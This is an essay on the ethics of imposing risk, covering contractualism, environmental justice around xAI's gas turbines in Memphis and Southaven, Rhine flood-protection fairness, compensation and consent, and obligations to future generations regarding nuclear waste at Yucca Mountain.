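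A more serious problem for the ex ante verdict is that it changes with the timing of the decision. Suppose the ten patients are citizens of the same country, and its government has to divide its budget before anyone knows who will fall ill. The treatment then lowers each citizen's risk of death by one in ten million, and the research lowers it by five in ten million. Every citizen has better prospects with the research, so the argument Frick used for Ann now supports the research. A month later, when the ten know who they are, the same reasoning supports the treatment. The government could bind itself to the earlier decision, but it would then have to tell ten dying people that their claim is weaker than it seems.

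This reply does not apply when the people at risk are not yet born, because they could never have been among today's patients. Curran uses Arthur as a model for that situation in arguing against longtermism, the view that we should give great or even overriding weight to improving the far future. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, she argues that contractualism is largely incompatible with this view. In *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), she limits the argument to reasons of beneficence, so people may still have reasons of self-interest to prevent a catastrophe. Arthur also did not create the danger. A company that did would have to justify imposing it, which is harder than justifying a choice about whom to help.

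Public health officials have long faced a milder form of this dilemma, known as the prevention paradox, after the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose. They want to save as many people as possible and also to help those most at risk, and sometimes they can't do both. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that ex ante contractualism matches common intuitions in many such cases but perhaps not in all. He concludes that any ethics of risk needs the considerations it identifies, even if it is incomplete on its own. On a view that also counts the total number of deaths, a large enough difference in deaths could override individual complaints, but a regulator would have to decide how large is enough.

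Curran notes that readers may take her argument as evidence against the refusal to aggregate, since the argument also seems to count against preparing for natural disasters. She suggests that perhaps no moral theory can consistently forbid letting a man die to spare others small inconveniences and also permit spending on catastrophic risks. But her result depends on the spending reducing each person's risk only slightly. A dyke that lowers a town's yearly chance of drowning from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 reduces each inhabitant's risk by 9 in 10,000, so each has a claim to the dyke 1,800 times as strong as anyone's claim to Arthur's research.

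## Should regulators equalise risk between rich and poor?

The site B example assumes that the people who would live beside the plant are poor. American researchers have found for decades that pollution falls more heavily on some groups than on others, although exposure varies more with race than with income. Research on this pattern and campaigns against it are both called environmental justice.

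Bekbulat, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PM2.5 air pollution inequities in the US by sector and state*, studied fine particles (PM2.5), which contribute to about 65,000 premature deaths a year in the United States. They used a government inventory of emissions from 2002 to 2019 and a model to estimate the average concentration of particles in each census tract from each of 11 economic sectors. They then compared each group's average exposure with the average for everyone in the same state.

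By 2019, industry was the largest source of unequal exposure in nearly all states. In the median state, Black residents breathed air with 0.14 micrograms per cubic metre more industrial PM2.5 than the average resident in 2002, and 0.11 more in 2019. Average exposure also fell, so the gap stayed at about 12% of the average. For people on low incomes, the gap was only about 0.5%, or 0.004 micrograms per cubic metre.

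Whether the gap for Black residents has improved depends on how one measures fairness. The absolute gap, which determines the extra danger to health, shrank by about a fifth. The proportional gap did not change, so someone who thinks that people should bear burdens in fair proportions will see no improvement. The figures come from a model, but its results for coal power closely match those of an independent study. They do not show why the gap exists.

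State averages can also hide the risk to people on a poor street beside a refinery. *High populations near fossil fuel energy infrastructure* counts the people who live within 1.6 kilometres of such sites.

In this comparison, the share of people living that close was 1.19 times as high in mostly Black census blocks as in mostly white ones, and 1.33 times as high in mostly Hispanic ones.

However, moving industrial sites would not remove most of the harm. Vohra, Marais and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The health burden and racial-ethnic disparities of air pollution* that air pollution from American oil and gas caused 91,000 premature deaths in 2017, and that racial and ethnic minorities again faced the greatest disparities. About 96% of the health burden came from using the fuel, for example in vehicles and power stations, and the rest came from wells, pipelines and refineries.

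### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

A current dispute concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX and calls itself SpaceXAI. It runs two large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The grid could not supply enough electricity in time, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers.

According to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, the neighbourhoods around Colossus 1 are mostly Black, and industry surrounded these neighbourhoods long before xAI arrived. Wittenberg (2025), in *'How come I can't breathe?'*, reported that the area leads Tennessee in emergency visits for asthma, and that none of the 35 turbines then on the site had the pollution controls that federal rules typically require. The county later gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, and xAI removed the others.

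The turbines for Colossus 2 stand just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In January 2026 the company said it was running 27, but by July state regulators had counted 69. At least ten schools lie within two miles. Taylor Logsdon, who lives nearby in a mixed-income neighbourhood, told Scientific American that the noise keeps her children awake. Her husband earns $21 an hour, and she said she doubts the family could afford to move.

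Studies of air quality around xAI's Colossus 1 data centre have looked at different pollutants and reached different results. A University of Memphis team, writing in The Conversation (*Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*), used xAI's own emission figures to estimate that the site's turbines would add about 1% to PM2.5 in two nearby neighbourhoods. Satellite data showed no significant change. University of Tennessee researchers, working at the request of TIME magazine, found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels had risen by 79% immediately around the data centre and by 9% in Boxtown, a Black neighbourhood two and a half miles away, while average levels had risen by 3%.

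These findings are compatible, since a turbine can cause sharp peaks of one gas without adding much to the yearly average of fine particles. Even 1% may matter, though, because PM2.5 in the area was already above the national limit of 9 micrograms, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set in 2024. One per cent of that limit is 0.09 micrograms, almost as much as the whole industrial gap for Black residents in the median state.

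Less is known about Southaven. Logsdon's own monitors recorded PM2.5 above the EPA's daily standard about a third of the time over four months, but could not measure how much of it came from the turbines. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, estimates that the plant could emit more than 5,000 US tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but no court has tested that figure.

Mississippi's environmental regulator let the turbines run for up to a year without air permits because it considered them "temporary" and "mobile", according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). It later let some of them stay longer. The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026, and the federal Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on national security grounds. International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution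 Lawsuit* reports that Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October.

On 30 October she also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, 2026). She had not yet decided whether to order the turbines to be shut down. The regulator replied that her ruling does not bind it (Mississippi Today, *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges*). On 30 November the federal government asked permission to appeal against her refusal to end the case (Setty, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, 2026).

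### The same ceiling for everyone

One non-welfarist response to such cases is a limit on individual risk that applies to everyone, however large the total benefit of exceeding it. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as generally unacceptable for workers, and one above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for members of the public. Dutch law sets a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 a year for homes, schools and hospitals near hazardous plants. Dutch officials calculate the risk for an imaginary person who stays at the location all year without protection, so the result does not depend on who lives there.

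Site B fails both tests, with a risk nine times the British limit for the public and 900 times the Dutch one. Sites A and C just meet the Dutch limit. Because a site like C can meet it, the Dutch separately assess accidents that could kill many people. A defender of the ceiling has to accept the extra expected death per decade at A to protect each resident of B.

In its document, the HSE combines an equity-based approach, which gives everyone an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, with approaches based on costs and benefits and on good technology. The ceiling protects individuals first, and below it companies must keep reducing risks unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

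A ceiling also avoids the levelling-down objection to equality, because it never gives a regulator a reason to raise anyone's risk. But it still allows large inequalities. Under the British limit, a rich suburb could face a risk of 1 in 10 million and a poor one a risk of 1 in 11,000, which is about 900 times as high.

Which risks regulators count matters at least as much as the limit they set. If they assess each plant separately, a neighbourhood with ten plants can face ten times the permitted risk even though every plant complies. The turbines in Memphis added little to the particles in the air, but the air already contained more than the national limit. Someone who judges the turbines alone may accept an addition of 1%, whereas someone who judges everything that residents breathe cannot accept any addition.

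Equal air quality would not equalise risk either, because the same concentration of nitrogen dioxide is more dangerous in a district where many people have asthma. Vohra and colleagues similarly note that differences in underlying disease can widen disparities in harm. A ceiling on individual risk would therefore require stricter emission limits near people who are already ill.

### What fairness costs on the Rhine

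The cost of distributing risk more fairly is hard to estimate in general, but flood protection gives some idea. After a severe flood on the Elbe in 2002, the German state of Saxony reinforced its embankments. They held in the 2013 flood, but Saxony-Anhalt, the next state downstream, suffered greater losses than in 2002, probably partly because less water had escaped upstream. *Efficient or Fair?* (Ciullo, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2020) uses a computer model to examine similar conflicts on the lower Rhine.

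The model divides the river's floodplain into six areas, four mainly Dutch and two German, with 70 places where the defences might fail. Planners can raise embankments by up to a metre, choose from 156 projects that give the river more room, and change how much water flows into each of its branches. A plan's total cost is its construction cost plus the flood damage expected over 200 years, with damage discounted at 3.5% a year. The Dutch may invest at most €1 billion.

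A search algorithm looked for the best plans under four rules. Two of them, equal reduction and equal percentage reduction, sound alike but have different effects. If expected damage is €100 million in one area and €20 million in another, cutting each by €10 million leaves €90 million and €10 million, while cutting each by 50% leaves €50 million and €10 million.

| Rule | What the algorithm looked for | Result |
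|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | Lowest total cost | Low total costs, but about half the plans raised the risk in the IJssel valley |
| Cost-benefit with a safeguard | Lowest total cost, with no area worse off than before | Every area gained, though areas with low initial risk sometimes gained little |
| Equal reduction | Low total cost and the same reduction in expected damage everywhere | More investment and more damage; some plans had a higher total cost than doing nothing |
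| Equal percentage reduction | Low total cost and the same percentage reduction everywhere | More investment, but about as much damage as under the cost-benefit rules |

Ciullo and colleagues show how total cost trades off against inequality, and do not give a single price for fairness. Equal reductions were poor value because they diverted money from the areas where it would prevent the most damage. Equal percentages required more spending on embankments and river projects, but the area with the highest remaining risk had its best result under this rule. The occasional increase in risk in the IJssel valley under this rule appeared only when the researchers tested the plans against a larger set of floods.

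The safeguard in the second rule resembles one in the EU Floods Directive, which bars countries from adopting measures that significantly increase flood risk upstream or downstream. This gives people in places like Saxony-Anhalt some protection without requiring every area to gain equally.

But the study does not show what it would cost to equalise risk between rich and poor. It measures damage in euros, so an area can have a high risk because its buildings are expensive, and it does not separate the wealthy and deprived communities within each area. Ciullo and colleagues call the fourth rule prioritarian, but it gives priority to areas with large expected losses, not to people with low well-being. The damage estimate also excludes deaths, for which Dutch policy sets another ceiling. By 2050, nobody living behind the main flood defences should have more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of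 dying in a flood.

### Paying people for the risk

Under the British ceilings, a resident at site B could take a job at the plant and face a 9 in 10,000 risk of death, just within the limit for workers, but the plant could not impose the same risk on her at home. A worker receives a wage and can resign. This suggests that a higher risk might also be fair to neighbours, provided somebody pays them for it.

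In *The Injustice of Risk Imposition and ex ante Compensation*, Ferretti defends an administrative levy that polluters would pay in advance to everyone exposed, including those who never fall ill. The money is meant to improve people's prospects, or overall freedom, not to restore lost welfare.

Tort law, which pays only after harm, works badly for air pollution. If a child living near ten factories develops asthma, her parents can rarely prove which factory caused it, whereas a levy requires only an estimate of exposure. The levy also gives something to people who later die of the pollution.

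The levy can still encourage companies to put plants in the wrong place. At $10 million per statistical life, it would be $9 million a year at B ($9,000 per resident) and $10 million at A ($10 per resident), so a company minimising its levy would choose B. If the levy reflected residents' own valuation of safety, which is half as high at B because the residents there are poor, it would be only $4.5 million at B. A uniform rate reduces the incentive to choose B but does not remove it, so a levy needs a ceiling as well.

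The case for compensating people after they are harmed is strongest when the victim is easy to identify. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm to debris from a passing aircraft. Jeb is one of ten million people who live under flight paths. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of such an injury, so about ten will be injured. Suppose fair compensation for an arm is $1 million, or $10 million for ten victims. Paying that $10 million in advance would give each person under the flight paths one dollar, and Jeb would have no further claim after losing his arm.

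The article calls this the callousness objection to ex ante contractualism. An ex post contractualist does not discount Jeb's injury, so they can demand full compensation for it. Compensation also makes the ex post view less restrictive, since a society may be able to justify air travel to Jeb if it pays him properly. The article endorses something like Cai's principle that anyone who imposes a risk must guarantee its victims enough compensation to reasonably reduce their harm.

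An ex ante contractualist could reply that people under the flight paths would rather have $1 million of insurance than a dollar in cash. The insurance therefore gives each person a better prospect at the same cost to the airlines, even before anyone knows who will be hurt. This reply is plausible when money can repair much of the loss and someone can prove the cause. Ferretti's levy is better when the cause is uncertain.

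Memphis has tried another kind of compensation. A city ordinance directs 25% of the property tax from xAI's facilities, up to $100 million, to public projects within five miles of two of the company's sites. Only 1% of this money is set aside for environmental work. The payments go to districts, not individuals, and they do not rise when the company adds turbines. They also come from tax revenue that the city could have spent elsewhere, so other Memphis residents bear part of the cost. KeShaun Pearson, a local campaigner, would prefer a moratorium on new data centres.

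Some communities want the money. Southaven's mayor expected xAI's expansion to bring more than 100 jobs and about $60 million in extra revenue for the city, the county and the schools. A welfarist can reasonably object that banning such a deal deprives poor people of the income and does nothing about the other dangers of poverty. If a company offered each resident of B $15,000 a year to bear a risk they would accept for $4,500, a ban would make them worse off by their own standards.

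The usual answer is that need weakens consent. Silva and Smith (2022), in *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, draw on Hansson's example of someone who takes a job in a mine because he needs the money. He did not choose the circumstances that made the job his best option. Similarly, if a town can repair its schools only by accepting a power plant, its agreement may mostly reflect how badly it needs the repairs.

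That is a good reason to fund the schools anyway, but a weaker reason to ban the plant if nobody else will fund them. A better reason to limit the risk is that a town's agreement does not mean every resident has consented. The revenue goes to the public budget, while the noise and fumes mostly affect the nearest streets, including children, who cannot consent. A regulator could let communities bargain over risks below the limit without letting a majority trade away the safety of the people living closest to the plant.

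### A say in where the plant goes

Compensation treats residents as people who are owed something, but it can leave the decision to others. In *Justice, Democracy, and Hazardous Siting* (1998), the political theorists Christian Hunold and Iris Marion Young argued that people who will live with a hazardous facility should share the authority to decide where it goes. They wanted the discussion to include everyone affected, begin early, and give participants equal access to information and resources.

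The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette reached a similar conclusion in *Environmental Justice* (2002). She treats equality as the default, so anyone who wants an unequal distribution has to justify it. She also applies the medical standard of informed consent to communities, so residents must receive the relevant information, understand it and be free to refuse.

The process in Southaven was poor by these standards. A few days before the company announced the project, the alderman William Jerome signed an agreement that barred him from discussing it in public. More than 300 people came to the state's hearing on 41 permanent turbines. Everyone who spoke opposed them, but the company got its permit. According to local reports that Scientific American cites, no member of the permit board attended the hearing.

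Krystal Polk, a Black resident whose house faces the plant, remembers that representatives of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, visited her family several times before it built a gas plant nearby. They explained the project and asked about the family's concerns. She says that xAI never came. The utility's visits gave the family a chance to object before construction began, though not a vote.

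People also need evidence to have a say. In *Risk justice*, de Goër de Herve, Schinko and Handmer (2023) treat the question of whose knowledge counts as part of procedural justice, and point out that people need time and money to take part. Logsdon had to install her own air monitors, and the neighbourhoods closest to Colossus 1 have no permanent official monitors. Without data, residents can describe the noise and the smell but struggle to dispute a company's emission estimates.

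But if every community could refuse, paralysis would return. Rich towns also tend to have more lawyers and better connections, so a process that rewards resistance could push plants towards the poor. One remedy is to make several communities decide together, knowing that one of them must take the plant. Each would then have to explain to the others why it should be spared. The larger towns could still outvote a place like B, so its residents would need a ceiling on risk that no vote could override.

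### What American law requires now

The United States no longer has a general federal policy of environmental justice. In 1994 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to identify and address disproportionate harm to minority and low-income communities, though his executive order gave those communities no right to sue. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, along with President Biden's 2023 order on the same subject, and told agencies to close their environmental justice offices.

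Civil rights law is a weak substitute. The Supreme Court decided in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs cannot sue to enforce federal rules against unintentional discrimination by recipients of public money. They have to prove intent, which is difficult when officials can say they chose a site for its cheap land or existing power line. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the ban on unintentional discrimination from its own rules for such recipients.

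States can still go further. A 2020 New Jersey law requires regulators to consider the pollution a community already bears before permitting certain new facilities. They must refuse a new plant that would add to a disproportionate burden, unless it serves a compelling public interest in that community. This rule is close to a cap on total exposure. Tennessee and Mississippi have no comparable law.

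The NAACP therefore relies on the permit requirements of the Clean Air Act, which are the same in a rich suburb. Mississippi Today reports that Judge Brown wrote that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments decline to enforce the Act. If the NAACP wins, xAI may have to shut down the temporary turbines or obtain permits for them. But Mississippi has already approved the site's 41 permanent turbines, and state regulators did not have to ask whether the people nearby already carried more than their share. Environmental groups are challenging that permit.

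## What do present people owe to future people who will bear the risk?

The people of Southaven could attend a hearing and go to court. Someone who lives near today's nuclear waste in 20,000 years can do neither, and cannot vote on where the waste goes. Suppose one such person, Mira, farms beside a buried waste store whose canisters have begun to leak, giving her a small chance of dying of cancer. Three arguments suggest that we owe her less than we owe a present-day neighbour, or nothing: her death would come much later, she would not have existed without decisions like ours, and she can do nothing for us.

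### What a later death weighs

Analysts who discount future lives treat a death like a sum of money due at a later date. At a yearly rate r, a death in t years has the weight

1 / (1 + r)^t

At an annual discount rate of 3%, a death in 200 years counts for about 1/370 of a death today. The table shows how many later deaths together count as much as one today.

| Discount rate | In 200 years | In 1,000 years | In 10,000 years |
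|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2 | 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| 1% | 7.3 | about 21,000 | more than 10⁴³ |
| 3% | about 370 | about 7 trillion | more than 10¹²⁸ |

At 3%, no possible number of deaths in Mira's time could outweigh a single death now.

The usual argument for such a rate is that money grows. If preventing a death is worth $10 million and investments return 3% a year, about $27,000 invested today will become $10 million in 200 years. Spending more than that now to prevent one death in 200 years therefore looks wasteful. The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit replied in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992) that the growth of money does not make the death matter less. The argument also assumes that someone will invest the money and pass it on to the people at risk, but nobody has set up such a fund for the next 200 years.

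Later people will probably also be richer. Economists often set the discount rate with a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey (1928):

r = δ + εg

Here g is the growth rate of income, ε is the elasticity used to weight money by income, and δ is a preference for well-being simply because it comes earlier. With growth of 2%, ε at 1.4 and δ at 0.2%, the discount rate is 3%. Discounting for growth makes sense for money, but dying is not a smaller loss to a richer person, and richer people pay more for safety. If the value they put on a life rises with income with elasticity ε, it grows by 2.8% a year, which cancels everything in the discount rate except δ. A death in 200 years then counts for about two-thirds of a death today. For a similar reason, the British Treasury starts at 1.5% for risks to life and health, instead of its standard 3.5%.

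Part of the remaining term, δ, can represent the chance that humanity will have died out, which the economist Nicholas Stern put at 0.1% a year in his 2006 review of climate policy. This adjusts for the probability that Mira will live, and her life still gets full weight if she does. Favoring people merely because they live earlier is harder to defend. Ramsey called it ethically indefensible, and Rawls also rejected it.

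Economists who keep such a preference worry that if thousands of generations may follow and each counts equally, a government that maximises total well-being could ask present people to give up almost anything that would help later ones a little. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that each generation may favour itself to some degree. That is a reasonable limit on sacrifice, but it does not justify placing a low value on Mira's life. People can refuse to live in poverty for her sake and still accept that they must not poison her well.

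### A victim who owes us her life

Parfit described a case much like Mira's in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A community chooses a risky energy policy over a safe one. The risky policy makes people somewhat richer for a century and involves burying nuclear waste where no earthquake is likely for a few hundred years. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people.

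An energy policy on this scale changes where people live, whom they meet and when they conceive their children. A child conceived a month later would have been a different child, so after a few centuries the two policies would have led to entirely different populations. The victims of the risky policy would never have been born under the safe one. If their lives were worth living despite ending early, the risky policy did not make them worse off, so on the standard account it did not harm them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

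Parfit had no doubt that the choice was wrong, and welfarists can easily agree. They can say that if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome with worse lives is worse, even if no particular person is harmed. Non-welfarists who start from individual complaints have more trouble explaining why the choice was wrong. Under Hansson's rule, for example, whether a risk is acceptable depends on whether the system of risk-taking works to the advantage of the person exposed. If Mira owes her existence to the economy that produced the waste, almost any leak would seem acceptable.

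Rights theorists reply that someone can have a complaint without having been made worse off. In 1986 the philosopher James Woodward imagined an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal saved the man's life, yet the airline violated his right to equal treatment. Similarly, a company can violate Mira's right to safe water even though she would not exist without the company. The right need not belong to anyone alive today. If someone hides a bomb under a school and sets the timer for twenty years, the children in the classroom when it goes off will have a right not to be blown up, whoever they are.

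Parfit objected that people who are glad to be alive might waive such a right. Mira might, but nobody can waive it for her in advance, and she could be glad to be alive and still angry about what someone put in her water. Contractualists reach a similar conclusion by asking what anyone in Mira's position could object to, which does not require knowing who will occupy it.

This appeal to rights works for poisoned wells, but less well for policies that only leave later people poorer. If we use up the cheap oil and Mira's contemporaries still have enough to live on, it is unclear which of their rights we have violated. Parfit's comparison of the two populations applies to both kinds of policy, which is an advantage of the welfarist approach.

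### Nothing in return

These rights do not depend on what Mira can give us. Ferretti's proposal is more open to objection, because she treats risk as a burden of cooperation, and Mira cannot cooperate with us.

According to theories of indirect reciprocity, we inherited roads, medicines and knowledge from people we cannot repay, so we owe it to the next generation to pass on at least as much. Axel Gosseries calls this the descending model in *Three Models of Intergenerational Reciprocity* (2009). The political philosopher Brian Barry had doubted that gifts create such debts. He pointed out that a person who accepts a toffee apple from a stranger does not have to start giving toffee apples to others. We had even less choice about inheriting a society, so it is even harder to describe that inheritance as a loan.

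Waste also fits the descending model badly. If only the overall inheritance matters, we may leave any amount of waste as long as we leave enough science and infrastructure to compensate. But the waste will reach Mira even if no one passes it on, whereas those benefits must pass through some 800 generations, any of which could squander them.

The overlap between neighbouring generations does not solve the problem either. Each generation can cooperate with the next and so has some reason to treat it decently. But a well-built repository may leak only after hundreds of generations have lived safely beside it, and none of them would have a complaint of its own against the one before.

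Rawls's answer, the just savings principle, does not rely on exchange. He imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing which generation they belong to. In his later version, they choose the rate of saving that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Each generation must save until just institutions are secure, and then may stop adding to the stock. Rawls had capital and institutions in mind, but his reasoning can extend to hazards. People who did not know whether they would live in our century or Mira's would not let ours use the electricity and leave hers with a waste leak that a modest charge could prevent. The charge need not be large. American nuclear power companies paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour into a federal disposal fund, under a 1982 law that makes those who generate the waste pay for its disposal.

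If this argument succeeds, Mira has a claim to a fair share of risk because our scheme endangers her and because anyone in Rawls's thought experiment could, for all they know, be her. Her claim would then no longer rest on cooperation. Defenders of Ferretti's proposal can accept this, but they would then be using cooperation to explain why those who benefit have duties, and something else to explain whom those duties protect.

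### Two limits for Yucca Mountain

Governments have accepted some duty to people like Mira. The International Atomic Energy Agency published the main treaty on nuclear waste, the *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management* (1997), which took effect in June 2001. Article 1 sets the aim of meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Article 4 is more exact, saying that countries must strive to avoid actions whose reasonably predictable impacts on future generations would be greater than those they permit for the current generation.

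The United States had to express a duty like this in numbers when it planned a national nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, in the Nevada desert. Congress made the mountain the only candidate site in 1987 and approved it in 2002 over Nevada's objection. The plan was to bury up to 70,000 tonnes of waste about 300 metres underground. The government stopped work on the project around 2010 and has not built the repository.

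EPA issued the first safety standard in 2001. It limited the radiation dose from the waste to 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years. The limit applied to an imaginary person living about 18 kilometres from the repository, with habits that put them at the high end of local exposure. Background radiation from the ground and the sky, measured outdoors in the nearest valley, is about 110 millirem a year. The Department of Energy also had to calculate doses for later periods, but the standard set no limit on them.

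EPA's 10,000-year cut-off left out what could be the most dangerous period. In 1995 the National Academy of Sciences had advised that people might not face the highest risk until tens or hundreds of thousands of years after disposal. It thought scientists could predict the behaviour of the rock for about a million years, and found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000. In *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit struck down the cut-off because Congress had ordered EPA to follow the Academy's findings and recommendations, and EPA had rejected them. The ruling was about that statute and left open what we owe to later people. EPA also notes that the court did not find that the standard gave too little protection.

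In response, EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) kept the limit of 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem from then until 1,000,000 years after disposal. If each sievert of radiation (100,000 millirem) adds about a 5% chance of fatal cancer, as is commonly assumed, a person exposed at the first limit would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 130,000, and a person exposed at the second about 1 in 20,000. Both risks are within the British ceiling for members of the public but exceed the Dutch one.

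### Can the looser limit be fair?

Suppose that after the first 10,000 years, a community of 1,000 people receives the maximum permitted dose for 100,000 years. With a limit of 100 millirem, the waste would kill about 5,000 people over that time. With a limit of 15 millirem, it would kill about 750. A regulator who discounts at 3% would see no difference between these figures and would have no reason to set a limit for this later period. A regulator who counts every death equally would see about 4,250 extra deaths under the looser limit. A contractualist would add that the looser limit exposes each person to almost seven times the risk that the government allows for someone living there today.

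EPA accepted that we have obligations to future generations but denied that these obligations require the same limit at all times. It could cite the Academy, which had written that a uniform limit would be consistent with the principle that future people should face no greater risks than we would accept today, but that whether to express the principle this way or another was a matter for social judgement.

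The agency pointed out that 100 millirem is the limit that international bodies recommend for the public today, so later people would have the protection we consider adequate for ourselves. But the international limit covers a person's exposure from all regulated sources together. Under the second tier, a single repository may expose a person to the full 100 millirem, whereas a present-day neighbour may receive only 15 millirem from it. Whether the standard satisfies the Joint Convention therefore depends on whether 100 or 15 millirem counts as what we permit now.

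EPA relied more on uncertainty. Its analysts modelled an imaginary repository that would just meet the 15-millirem limit at 10,000 years, and found that the spread of estimated doses grew about a hundredfold by the time of the peak. A wider spread matters because the regulator compares the average estimate with the limit, and a few very high estimates can pull up the average. Suppose the middle estimate of Mira's dose is 1 millirem both early and late, but the high estimates go from 100 times the low ones to 10,000 times. If the estimates follow a lognormal curve, a common choice for such quantities, the average rises from about 2.7 to about 50 millirem. The repository would meet a 15-millirem limit early on and fail it later, even though the middle estimate had not changed.

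This explains why the same limit becomes harder to meet, but it is little comfort to Mira. If the chance of cancer is proportional to the dose, an uncertain dose that averages 50 millirem gives her the same risk as a certain dose of 50. Our ignorance raises her risk, as far as we can judge it, and the looser limit makes her bear the increase. EPA could instead have kept the limit at 15 millirem and asked for weaker evidence that a repository would meet it in the remote future, but it did not want a "soft target" that a repository could exceed by any amount. That is a fair worry about enforcement, but not a reason to think Mira is entitled to less protection.

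A better defence of the looser limit starts from the waste that already exists. When the court ruled, more than 161 million Americans lived within 75 miles of a temporary store. If no repository could show that it would meet a strict limit for a million years, the waste would stay at the surface. People would have to guard it there, and people in Mira's time might inherit a worse danger from abandoned stores. A regulator could justify the looser limit to her on those grounds, but only after checking that a stricter one would keep the waste at the surface.

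Defenders can also ask why radioactive waste needs a million-year limit when other poisons have none. *Nuclear Waste and the Distant Future*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the Academy itself advised EPA to consider consistent policies for long-lived hazardous materials, whether radioactive or not. EPA had used 10,000 years for other hazardous waste. So regulators treat Mira inconsistently, but they could also fix this by protecting her better from chemicals.

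### Making the danger shorter

The philosopher Behnam Taebi thinks the two limits reveal a problem with burying long-lived waste at all. In his 2010 dissertation, *Nuclear Power and Justice between Generations*, he argues that planners who rely on a repository for so long have to make large assumptions about the remote future, and end up giving remote generations less protection. He finds no solid moral justification for this. Because the uncertainty comes from the length of time, he would rather shorten the time a repository has to last.

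Taebi measures the lifetime of waste by how long it takes to become no more radiotoxic than the same amount of uranium ore. Spent fuel takes about 200,000 years without recycling, mostly because of the plutonium. Reprocessing separates out the uranium and plutonium for reuse, leaving waste that takes about 5,000 to 10,000 years. A further technique, partitioning and transmutation, would also separate out most of the other long-lived elements and convert them into shorter-lived ones, reducing the time to between 500 and 1,000 years. Mira would then be safe from the waste even if the repository failed.

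The technique was still confined to laboratories when Taebi wrote, and developing it would cost present people a lot of money and expose them to additional risks. Reprocessing already reduces the danger to later people while adding to present risks, since it requires workers to handle more radioactive material and separates plutonium that can be used in weapons. Taebi and Kloosterman treat the choice of whether to reprocess as a conflict of values between generations.

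Taebi holds that the duty not to harm future people is more compelling than the duty to leave them resources, and that it extends further into the future. Both duties can give way to more important ones. This order of priority seems right, because we receive the electricity and can decide how to produce it, while Mira has no say and receives only the waste. But it doesn't settle how much extra risk a reprocessing plant worker should bear for her. Her risk at the stricter limit would be about 1 in 130,000 a year, and a worker who faced a higher risk in order to reduce hers further could reasonably object.

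Waiting for better technology means that someone must look after the nuclear waste in the meantime. Future people also differ in their interests. The philosopher Céline Kermisch distinguishes close future generations, who still know what the waste is and where it lies, from remote ones, who have forgotten. People who remember the waste might want to dig it up to reuse the fuel or repair a canister, but for people who have forgotten it, a repository that is easy to open is only more dangerous. Kermisch concludes that retrievable disposal has fewer benefits than experts usually assume. According to Schwarz (2022), she considers permanent geological disposal the best option for remote generations, while closer ones may need something different.

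### Later generations in court

Courts have mostly protected future people through claims brought on behalf of living ones. When the government questioned whether environmental groups had a right to sue in the Yucca Mountain case, the groups relied on Ed Goedhart, who lived eighteen miles from the site. The D.C. Circuit replied that burying 70,000 tonnes of waste near his home was a sufficient injury in itself, even though radioactive material might not reach his community for thousands of years. His claim helped to secure a limit that protects people who will live there long after him.

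The German Federal Constitutional Court took a similar approach in its climate ruling of March 2021. Young people had challenged a 2019 law that required Germany to cut its emissions by 55% from their 1990 level by 2030 but planned too little for the years after that. On one expert estimate, Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards, and the law would have let it use up most of that amount by 2030. The court reasoned that almost everything people do still causes some emissions, so the government would have had to impose drastic restrictions on the same young people later in their lives. It held that the law already endangered their freedom. Parliament responded by raising the 2030 target to 65% and bringing forward the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

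This ruling is one of the clearest uses of a non-welfarist principle by any court. The judges compared how much freedom people would have before and after 2030, and did not have to estimate anyone's well-being. They rejected the separate complaint that the state had failed in its duty to protect life and health. The freedom argument covers only people who were already alive. For those not yet born, the court relied on Article 20a of the constitution, which obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations but does not give individuals a right to sue.

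In a unanimous advisory opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice found that states have binding duties to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions. The court used fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting those duties, so governments should give due regard to the interests of future generations when they make policy. The court did not make fairness between generations a separate rule that a later generation could invoke, and advisory opinions are not binding.

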